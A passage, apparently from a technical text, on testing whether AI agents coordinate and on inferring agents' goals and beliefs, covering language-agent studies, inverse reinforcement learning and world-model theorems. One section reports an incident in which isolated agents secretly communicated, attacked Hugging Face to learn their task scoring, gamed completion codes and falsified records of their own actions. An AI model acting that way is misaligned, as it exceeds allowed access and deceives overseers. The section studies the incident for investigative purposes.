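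This kind of memory depended on training. Bhoopchand and colleagues made the demonstrator disappear at unpredictable times during training, which gave the agents a reason to remember the route. An agent whose demonstrator is always present can get the same reward just by staying close to it.

If an agent stops when its demonstrator leaves, it may have forgotten the route or never learned it, but it may also have learned to wait for a missing partner. To tell these apart, the investigator can bring the demonstrator back and have it stand still. If the agent then continues on the right route, it must have remembered the way.

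### What a failure leaves undecided

Most of these tests are easier to interpret when the agent responds or succeeds than when it doesn't. The table lists the other possible explanations for a failure.

| What the investigator changes | What a response or success can establish | What might explain a failure, apart from a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| One message for another that the sender also uses | The receiver acts on messages in that situation | The message added nothing to what the receiver could see, or its effect came later |
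| A partner's action | The other agent responds to that action | The action made no difference to the best response, or was too strange |
| The partner, for one from another training run | The skill extends to that partner | Unfamiliar states, clashing conventions or a partner that trained badly |
| The group | The agent does well in that company | The agent is a specialist in a group that already has enough of its kind |
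| The situation, to one with a clear right answer | The agent can deal with that situation | The agent misread the scene but would have known what to do |
| A rival's price, by a forced cut | The program responds to undercutting | The cut was too small or too brief to be worth punishing |
| The demonstrator's presence | The agent has retained what it needs to continue | The departure disrupted the agent, or it had too little time to learn |

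## Judging coordination among language-model agents

Two agents that run on the same language model can act alike without any contact. Suppose two copies each have to choose a meeting place in a city, and both choose the clock at the main station. Each copy might have chosen the clock anyway, because both have the same training. The match alone doesn't show that they coordinated, since the shared model is a common cause of both choices.

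An investigator can measure how often agents agree without communicating by running copies in separate sessions with the same prompt. If two agents that can talk choose the same place in 70% of runs, and two isolated copies do so in 65%, contact accounts for only about five percentage points of the agreement.

Messages between language models are also harder to judge than a robot's radio signals, which start out meaningless. A language model has learned from human writing, so its messages sound cooperative from the start. But an agent can write "Good plan, I'll take the left corridor" and then go right, so the tests for positive listening described earlier are just as necessary here. Many language models also write out reasoning before they act, which gives the investigator another kind of evidence.

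### Guessing a number without talking

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a game in which thinking alike doesn't help. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many others are playing.

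If all ten agents make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 187, they will alternate between 18 each, which makes 180, and 19 each, which makes 190. To reach 187 with these two numbers, seven agents have to guess 19 and three have to guess 18.

A group can also succeed by luck. If each of ten agents tosses a coin to choose between 18 and 19, exactly seven choose 19 in 120 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 12% of rounds. Over ten rounds, the group has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once without any coordination. In Riedl's preliminary tests, agents that behaved more randomly succeeded more often.

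He therefore used the partial information decomposition described earlier to analyse the information that the current guesses of two agents, A and B, give about their next guesses. The method splits this information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The information is redundant if A and B always guess the same number, and synergistic if their next guesses depend on whether one was high while the other was low.

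Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts, assigned at random. The first contained only the rules and advice on searching. The second added a persona, such as a quantum-computing engineer. The third also included an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles. Rearranging blocks of rounds destroys the order of events, but it also breaks the link between each agent's guesses and the feedback it received, so agents that only follow the feedback could exceed this baseline. He therefore also subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that each run a binary search, halving the remaining range after every answer.

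When guesses were sorted into two levels, high and low, synergy exceeded the baseline with all three prompts, though the evidence for the third was marginal in one analysis (p = 0.099). With three levels, the result depended on what was subtracted first.

| What Riedl subtracted | Rules only | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's steady trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
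| The behaviour of binary searchers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the second row stricter and concludes that only the third prompt produced synergy beyond what agents achieve by each following the feedback separately. This evidence is tentative, since correcting for three tests would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.075.

In a stronger result, the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt, where the p-value was far below one in a billion. Their guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair, so Riedl attributes the effect to alignment between pairs and not to anything that needs three agents at once.

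The prompts changed how the groups behaved, but success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. Of four other models that Riedl tested, only Llama 3.1 70B succeeded most often with the third prompt. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to illustrate that coordination needs both shared direction and different contributions. That is plausible, but Riedl set only the prompts, not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, so something else about the successful groups may have produced their synergy, redundancy and success.

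The feedback is both a common cause of the agents' guesses and the only way one agent can influence another. An investigator could separate these roles by recording one group's feedback and replaying it to ten agents in separate sessions. Those agents couldn't affect each other, so any synergy between them would come from the feedback alone.

### Varying who has to act with whom

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in alem, a simulated world where teams explore, trade, make tools and fight. In each episode, alem randomly sets which jobs need teamwork, how many agents each job needs, and whether they must act at the same moment or hand the job over within a short time. A team therefore can't succeed just by memorising who does what. Some jobs give no reward unless enough agents take part, while others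 give a smaller reward to an agent working alone.

A single setting changes the difficulty but not the layout of the world. At higher settings, more jobs need the whole team and handovers have to be faster. Agents also succeed less often at work outside their speciality, with a success rate of 70% on easy, 40% on medium and 10% on hard.

The researchers tested 13 language models that had no training in alem. Each team consisted of copies of one model. For comparison, they trained teams from scratch by reinforcement learning. The table shows some results on the hard setting, as percentages of the maximum reward for ordinary achievements and for achievements that need coordination.

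| Team | Ordinary reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of the 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Trained for 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.4 earned twice as much ordinary reward as the smaller Gemma model but less than half as much coordination reward. Trading looks cooperative, and GPT-5.4's teams made more trades than Gemini's (48.9 against 29.3), but they revived fallen teammates about half as often. An observer who counted only trades would have thought GPT-5.4's teams were better than Gemini's.

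The language models earned about the same average coordination reward on the easy and hard settings (6.6% and 6.9%), while the average for teams trained for 100 million steps fell from 20.0% to 5.6%. Most language-model teams probably failed for reasons that don't depend on the setting, such as not getting far enough to attempt the harder jobs.

Tessera and colleagues removed features one at a time and found that removing communication affected coordination the most. This is good evidence that messages affected what the teams did, but it doesn't show which messages mattered. Memory and reasoning helped when the agents used them to stick to plans with several steps.

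Copies of one model might all pick the same tree at the same moment and so complete a job that requires simultaneous action without responding to each other. Teams that mix different models provide a rough check. In early experiments, they scored about the average of what their members' models scored in teams of copies. If copies had gained much from making the same choices, the mixed teams should have scored lower. Handovers are a more direct test, because the second agent has to notice what the first has started and finish it in time.

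### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in late January 2026. It offers far more data than any experiment. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports 2.8 million registered agents and 12 million comments. But nobody controls what the agents read or which model each one uses.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) traced who interacted with whom and found that the network, like human social networks, was connected throughout, with short paths between accounts. Its author still thinks the activity may be a thin imitation of human conversation. Thousands of agents that each commented on a few prominent posts and never read the replies would also form a connected network.

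*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compares the wording of agents' posts and converts the posts into lists of numbers to compare their meanings. If two agents' posts become more alike, one agent may have influenced the other, but the agents may also run on the same model or be reacting to the same news.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and used the order of events to look for influence. After one of their posts received many upvotes, agents posted more, and their writing moved further from their stated personas. Threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies.

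These results fit the idea that agents respond to others, but a divisive topic could make both the first post and the replies hostile. Even if the replies do respond to the hostility, the agents that wrote them may not have changed, since a language model tends to match the tone of the text it is given. To find out whether the effect lasts, an investigator could check what the same agents write next in an unrelated thread.

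*Form Without Function* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion, finding that agents rarely returned each other's attention or argued, and that much of their activity was automated. This is consistent with *MoltNet*, because an agent can post more after receiving votes without ever replying to the voters.

When the agents' instructions changed, the amount of posting, commenting, spam and voting shifted, sometimes overnight, so the study attributes these behaviours to the instructions. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, and the study attributes these to the underlying models. This comparison is a useful way to look for the effects of a shared model, but anything else the agents had in common throughout, such as the software that runs them, could also explain the unchanged tone and vocabulary.

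Human involvement complicates all of these findings. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes Moltbook as having no human users in its interactions, but agents can be linked to human operators, and many also work as those people's assistants. An operator might write an agent's persona, tell it what to post about, or ask for more posts after one does well. Accounts post through an API, and a program could just as easily send text that a person wrote. A sudden trend among agents may therefore have come from their operators.

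An investigator could avoid this problem by running her own agents on the site with fixed instructions and randomly choosing which threads each one reads. Any systematic difference in what they later write would come from the threads.

### Reconstructing a collaboration from records

Records that show what each agent read, as well as what it wrote, make it easier to establish whether one agent influenced another. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

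METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

The investigators first checked whether they had the right transcripts. They picked 100 of the board's messages at random, traced 93 to the exact actions that posted them, and identified the likely author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

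About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so they were likely to have similar ideas. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, and METR believes this second agent had the idea independently. Some hours after that, an agent inspected another agent's new mailbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. From the messages alone, the idea would have seemed to spread from one agent to the next in every case. The investigators could distinguish copying from separate invention because they also knew what the agents had read and what they had written in their reasoning.

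Agents often seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests that, as copies of one model working on similar tasks, they already had much of the missing context.

Some messages changed what agents did. One agent asked the others for permission to email a dataset's owner, and another vetoed the idea. The first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and seems to have dropped the plan. In another case, an agent invited objections but went ahead after about 40 seconds, before anyone had replied. It appeared to consult the group but didn't give the others a realistic chance to object.

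The investigators were more confident about some conclusions than others.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents worked together on large projects | Messages traced to the agents that wrote and read them, including assignments that agents carried out | High |
| Together they achieved things that one agent could not have | Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others | Fairly high for those experiments, lower for other projects |
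| They attacked mainly to learn how their tasks were scored | Reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour | Moderate, because nobody had time to check the labels carefully |
| They knew that the attack was outside their task | Explicit statements in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts | High that agents often wrote this |
| They rarely tried to hide their actions from people | Searches of all the transcripts | Limited, because the searches could have missed clear cases |

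The labels for motives overlapped. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, while 21 wrote about helping their peers. When a language model chose one main motive for each agent, it chose interest in the scoring program for about 60% of them. METR warns that the first two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Agents' decisions to end their own runs are weaker evidence of altruism than they first seem, because many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance to pass. One wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so by its own account it gave up very little.

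The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A model shared by agents and investigators can therefore distort the investigation as well as the agents' behaviour.

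The records weren't entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI had deactivated the main model by then, so METR couldn't rerun an agent with a changed message. The evidence that agents influenced each other comes from what each agent read, what it did next, and what it wrote in between.

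### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning can reveal a false belief that would be very hard to infer from actions. The agents at OpenAI had to prove that they had completed each task by submitting a secret code, and they soon worked out how to generate the codes. Submitting one would have earned full marks, but many agents spent days looking for ways to make their success appear legitimate. Someone who saw only their actions might conclude that they didn't care about their scores. Their reasoning shows that they expected a program to check their transcripts as well, to determine how they had obtained the code, but OpenAI had never set up that second check.

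But an agent's explanation can be wrong. The agent that started the main message board later wrote that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously. According to METR, it apparently didn't realise how far its own messages had inspired the others. The message records are better evidence of what caused these events than the agent's reasoning, which is good evidence of how the agent described them.

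Riedl quotes a clearer example from the guessing game. An agent with a persona said that, in its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers", it was best to start near the middle. The model had no such experience, and its prompt had told it to start at the midpoint. That instruction is a much more likely cause of its guess.

Some causes of an agent's behaviour may never appear in its reasoning. An agent that writes "this will help my peers" explains its action without explaining why it tends to help peers. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned during training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR did not investigate this part of the training.

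Agents might also adjust their written reasoning for a reader. METR searched for agents that planned to do this to fool the scoring program and found none, even though many planned to alter the records of their actions. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so they may have had little pressure to learn to disguise it. The result may not hold for models trained differently.

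An investigator who can rerun an agent can test the reasons it gives. For the agent that mentioned cattle, she could remove the instruction to start in the middle while keeping the persona, then do the reverse. If only removing the instruction changes the first guess, the instruction was the cause, whatever the agent writes about its experience. She can also edit the agent's reasoning just before it acts. If she replaces a sentence about helping peers with one about earning points and the agent still shares its discovery, it didn't need the original sentence to do so. If it stops sharing, the sentence affected its action, though she would still have to find out what led the agent to write it.

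## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

The tests so far show whether an agent's actions depend on some piece of information. A more ambitious method is to try to infer what the agent wants and believes. The investigator assumes that the agent acts sensibly given some goal and some beliefs, then looks for the combination that best predicts its actions.

She can write the goal as a reward function R, which gives a number to everything that might happen, and the beliefs as a model of the world W, which may be wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

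P(R, W | actions) ∝ P(R, W) × P(a₁ | h₁, R, W) × … × P(a_T | h_T, R, W)

Here a₁ to a_T are the agent's actions, and h_t is its history before action a_t. P(R, W) is the probability she gave the pair before watching the agent. A pair gains probability when it predicts the agent's actions better than other pairs do.

To make predictions, she also needs a rule that connects goals and beliefs to actions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality:

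P(a | h, R, W) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(a) is the total reward the agent could expect after action a if W were true and it chose well from then on. An agent that follows this rule makes mistakes, but the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it. A higher β means fewer mistakes, and at β = 0 the agent chooses at random.

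### Three versions of the method

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct and searches only for the reward function. The investigator picks a candidate reward function, calculates how a sensible agent would act under it, and compares this with the recorded behaviour. She then adjusts the candidate and repeats until the predictions stop improving. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how accurate the result must be depends on its use. A wrong reward function is acceptable for making a robot copy a person, provided it helps the robot copy well, but not for finding out what the person was trying to do.

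Inverse planning applies the same reasoning to human observers. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used it to explain how people predict what an agent will do next from watching it.

Inverse rational control also estimates mistaken beliefs. It assumes that the agent acts sensibly given its own model of the world, and estimates that model and the reward function together. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) give a general scheme that covers this case. They describe an agent by two rules, where one turns observations into beliefs and the other turns beliefs into actions, so an agent may misjudge what it sees or choose badly given what it believes. The investigator fixes some features of the agent by assumption and estimates the rest.

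*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inferring what an agent can't see when its goal is already known. The simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it was colour-blind and treated every object as green. It also moved at random 10% of the time. From 100 recorded actions, the method assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see where the object was but not its colour.

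The method was much worse at estimating how often the agent moved at random. Its estimate was 40%, the highest value allowed, when the true rate was 10%. The calculation still had to include random moves. When the agent moved at random 30% of the time and the researchers left this out, the method wrongly attributed the extra errors to the agent being unable to see things that it could see.

### One left turn, three explanations

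Suppose a robot comes to a fork and turns left. The left path leads to a ball, and the right path leads to a cup but has a wet patch. The robot may want the ball. It may want the cup and wrongly believe that the cup is on the left. Or it may not care about either object and just want to avoid the wet patch.

Suppose also that under each explanation the robot takes its preferred path 90% of the time. The probability of a left turn is then 0.9 under all three, so seeing the robot turn left, even a thousand more times, would not help tell them apart. The table shows the probability of a left turn after each of three changes.

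| What the investigator does | Wants the ball | Wants the cup, wrong about where it is | Dislikes the wet patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shows the robot that the cup is on the right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Swaps the ball and the cup while the robot watches | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moves the wet patch to the left path | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the three explanations start out equally likely, and the robot still turns left after seeing the cup on the right, the probability that it wants the ball rises from a third to

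0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.47.

If it also turns left when the wet patch is on the left, the probability becomes

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09) ≈ 0.82.

But a robot that always turns left would have done the same in both tests. The formula divides probability only among the explanations the investigator lists, and she hadn't listed this one. She needs the swap to rule it out, because a robot that wants the ball should turn right after the swap. Similarly, the researchers who tested agents in a maze had to think of the floor as a possible cue before they could discover that one agent was following it.

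She may learn more by letting the run continue. If the robot wants the ball, it should pick it up. If it expected the cup, it should go back and try the other path, unless it never learned to search after a mistake. If it was only avoiding the wet patch, it has no reason to pick up anything.

The changes also have to affect what the robot believes. Showing it the cup has no effect if it acts only on its current camera image and can't see the cup from the fork. It would then turn left as before, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it didn't want the cup.

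### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with unlimited recordings, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The simplest gives zero reward for everything, so all actions are equally good and any behaviour is optimal.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised this problem in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions remain possible if the agent acts optimally and its reward depends only on its current state.

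Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the robot needs one step to enter the left corridor and another to reach the ball, which is worth 10. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so going to the ball is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the fork. Now suppose that entering the corridor also pays 4.5 and leaving it costs 5. Going to the ball is worth

4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9,

the same as before. If the robot enters the corridor and turns back, it gets 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, also the same as before. Someone who read the second reward function might think that the robot enjoys entering corridors, yet it would behave just like the first.

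Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. In general, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state that is zero where a run ends, and γ is the discount, 0.9 in this example. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. An investigator therefore can't tell the two reward functions apart by moving the ball or the corridor, but she doesn't need to if she only wants to predict what an optimal robot will do.

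Other ambiguities do affect predictions. Suppose a hatch gives the robot a ball half the time and a cup half the time. One reward function values each at 4, while another values the ball at 8 and the cup at 0. The hatch is worth 4 on average under both functions, so the robot should choose it over a certain reward of 3 either way. If someone refills the hatch so that it gives cups 90% of the time, and the robot learns this, the hatch is still worth 4 under the first function but only 0.8 under the second. The robot should then keep choosing the hatch under the first function but switch to the certain 3 under the second.

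Skalse and colleagues give a precise condition for when the ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that reward function R would produce, and g(R) whatever the investigator wants to calculate from it. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The robot's choices at the original hatch are enough to predict its choices there, but not its choices after the refill. The analysis covers environments with finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and assumes unlimited data. It therefore describes the best any method could do, and real recordings will leave more undetermined.

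What the data reveal also depends on how the agent makes mistakes. If a robot always takes the best option, the investigator learns which option it prefers but not by how much. If it follows the Boltzmann rule and turns left 90% of the time, then

β × (Q(left) − Q(right)) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2,

so its occasional right turns show how strong the preference is, provided that she knows β. But she will get this wrong if the robot turns right for some other reason, such as a sticking wheel. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong rule for how people act led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate rule reduced them.

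Observing the agent in more than one environment also helps, as Cao and colleagues showed in 2021. Amin and Singh had earlier shown that if an investigator could watch an agent act optimally under every possible set of environmental dynamics, the goals that fit its behaviour would differ only in harmless ways, such as scale. Nobody can observe an agent under every set of dynamics, and the result assumes the agent always acts optimally.

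### When the agent may plan badly

A robot that turns towards the ball may aim to reach it and plan well, or aim to avoid it and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so we cannot infer what the agent wants from its behaviour without assumptions about the planner.

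Unlike the three explanations at the fork, these can't be told apart by changing the situation. If planner p produces a policy from R, then a planner that first reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p does will produce the same policy from −R, so the two agents act identically in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the investigator knows the entire policy and the environment, so more data wouldn't help.

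When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the reversed pair is only slightly more complicated than the original, because it needs two extra minus signs.

Some pairs of planner and reward are simpler still but explain nothing. One has a reward of zero and a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, with a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Given a program for the true pair, one can run the true planner to get the policy, then build either of these pairs with a few more instructions. So these pairs can't be much more complicated than the true one, and they may be much simpler.

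Both results require a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that describes the true pair in one character, and simplicity would then favour it.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much more complicated than the empty ones. Their reasons are that human biases are numerous and detailed, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. The conjecture may apply less to a small trained robot, whose errors could be easier to describe. The argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, so it applies to robots as well.

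Both pairs make the same predictions about what the present robot will do, so the reversed pair doesn't matter for that purpose. It does matter if somebody improves the planner, because a better planner would make one robot reach the ball more efficiently and the other start to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people judge one another's goals, and often agree, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. An investigator can make such assumptions explicit, for example by ruling out planners that systematically do the opposite of what would help. Jarrett and colleagues accept that some assumptions are necessary but argue that they needn't include perfect rationality. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data before inferring the reward, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

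### Giving the agent a goal to find out what it expects

An investigator who can tell an agent what to do has an easier problem, because she already knows the goal and only has to infer the beliefs. If a robot reliably fetches what people ask for and turns left when she asks for the cup, it presumably expects the cup to be on the left.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on this idea in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal and the history of what has happened. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

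For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, the probabilities of moving between states must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the complete state and must not randomise its choices.

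Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and opens with probability p when the robot pushes it. To find out what the robot has learned about p, the investigator gives it a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can first press a red button, after which the door must open on each of the next three pushes, or first press a blue button, after which the door must stay shut on the next push.

If p is 0.7, the red option succeeds with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 and the blue one with probability 0.3, so a perfect agent presses red. If she requires four openings in a row instead, the red option's chance falls to 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 and the agent presses blue. The first press shows that p³ is at least 1 − p, and the second shows that p⁴ is at most 1 − p. From the two presses she can infer that p is between about 0.68 and 0.72, without seeing the robot push the door.

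The theorem uses a longer goal of the same kind. The agent chooses between having the door open at most k times in a fixed number of pushes and having it open more than k times. The investigator raises k until the agent switches from the second option to the first, which happens near the number of openings that a competent agent expects. Her estimate p̂ then satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

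A goal with N pushes has a depth of 2N + 1, because the agent must return to the door before each push. With p = 0.7 and ten pushes, the error is at most 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. For a perfect agent with 1,000 pushes, the error is at most 0.014.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If the door opens once in 100 pushes, a goal with 100 pushes allows an error of about 0.01, which is as large as the probability of the door opening. An agent could therefore be competent at such goals and still treat the door as permanently stuck.

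Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it only has to achieve goals at the next step. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work, so an observer can't infer any limit on the probabilities from its choices.

### Testing the procedure on agents with known models

Richens and colleagues tried a procedure like the one with the buttons in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random movement, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table shows the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

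| Longest goals used | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Depth 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| Depth 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents with more training, because they performed well on average.

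Goals deeper than 50 barely improved the estimates, but more training improved them a lot. This suggests that most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. With 20 states and five actions, 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each action in each state. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the best result in the table.

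However, these agents were built to learn an explicit model of their environment and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent is known to have one. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising implication, that a competent agent built without an explicit model must still have learned a model.

### Randomness and hidden states

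Most robots see only part of their surroundings, and many choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that presses red or blue by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and nothing can be inferred from its presses.

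Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, the investigator needs only goals with two alternatives, like the ones with the buttons. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because it defines success by what happens, whether or not the agent can tell. Since the goal has no time limit, a blind robot that pressed the right button and then wandered at random would eventually push the door often enough, and would succeed as often as a robot that could see. It would need to know p only for the first press. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for taking time, and that it does fail if success depends only on what the agent observes. An agent that always observes the same thing could then be optimal without knowing anything about the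 world.

### What the recovered model leaves open

Richens and colleagues' procedure infers a model of the world from an agent's behaviour and a goal that the investigator supplies, so it can't reveal the agent's own goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal, using behaviour and a model of the world. If the robot has a preference of its own, such as for red buttons, the investigator will mistake it for a belief about the door. She can check for this by swapping the buttons, since a robot that is comparing the two chances should then press the other one.

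The theorem is also about the real environment, since a competent agent would fail too often if its choices didn't reflect the true probabilities. To recover mistaken beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, instead of assuming that it is competent. The same questions then recover that model, including its errors, which makes the method similar to inverse rational control. If the robot's presses imply that p is 0.9 but the door opens 70% of the time, the robot may have a false belief or may have miscalculated which option was better.

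Current robots are often far from meeting either assumption. For example, when π0.5 was given new instructions in familiar scenes, it usually carried out its old training task. If it turned left when somebody asked for the cup, it might be repeating the route it had learned for another object.

Finally, recovering a model from an agent's choices doesn't show how the agent stores it. Suppose a huge table lists the correct button for every possible goal but contains no probabilities. An investigator could recover p from this table as easily as from a robot that had estimated p and calculated each answer. Richens and colleagues therefore claim only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. Other researchers use the term "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models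 for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy that only outputs actions can count as containing one implicitly.

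## Checking that the inference itself is right

Richens and colleagues could check the probabilities they recovered from an agent's choices because they had built agents with a known model of the world. Any behavioural test needs a similar check before anyone relies on it. The investigator runs the whole procedure, from recording to verdict, on agents known to have the skill being tested and on agents known to lack it. The miss rate is the share of skilled agents that the test fails to detect, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unskilled agents that it wrongly flags as skilled.

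### How often a positive verdict is right

Suppose a test detects 90% of coordinating teams and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It's tempting to conclude that a positive verdict is right 90% of the time, but that depends on how many teams coordinate in the first place. If one team in five does, then 200 teams in every 1,000 coordinate and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 80 of the other 800. The share of positive verdicts that are right is therefore

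180 / (180 + 80) ≈ 69%.

| Teams that coordinate | Correct positives per 1,000 teams | False alarms per 1,000 teams | Positive verdicts that are right | Negative verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| One in five | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| One in twenty | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99% |

The investigator rarely knows how common coordination is, so she should report the result for several plausible rates. Coordination is probably uncommon if simple baselines do well at the task, because training then gives agents little incentive to coordinate.

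A second test can help if its errors differ from the first test's. If two tests have the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will flag 162 of the 200 coordinating teams but only 8 of the others, so 95% of the teams flagged by both are coordinating. But two measures calculated from the same recordings will often be wrong in the same cases, for example because of an unrecorded door chime, so forcing one robot's move is a better second test.

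### Reference agents that are too easy

An investigator can fairly easily make an agent that certainly lacks a skill, by blinding it, removing its memory or scrambling its messages during training. It's harder to be sure that a trained agent has a skill, but sometimes a calculation can establish this. In the Prediction Game, for example, an agent that reliably predicts a partner with a three-step cycle correctly much more than a third of the time must be using what it sees.

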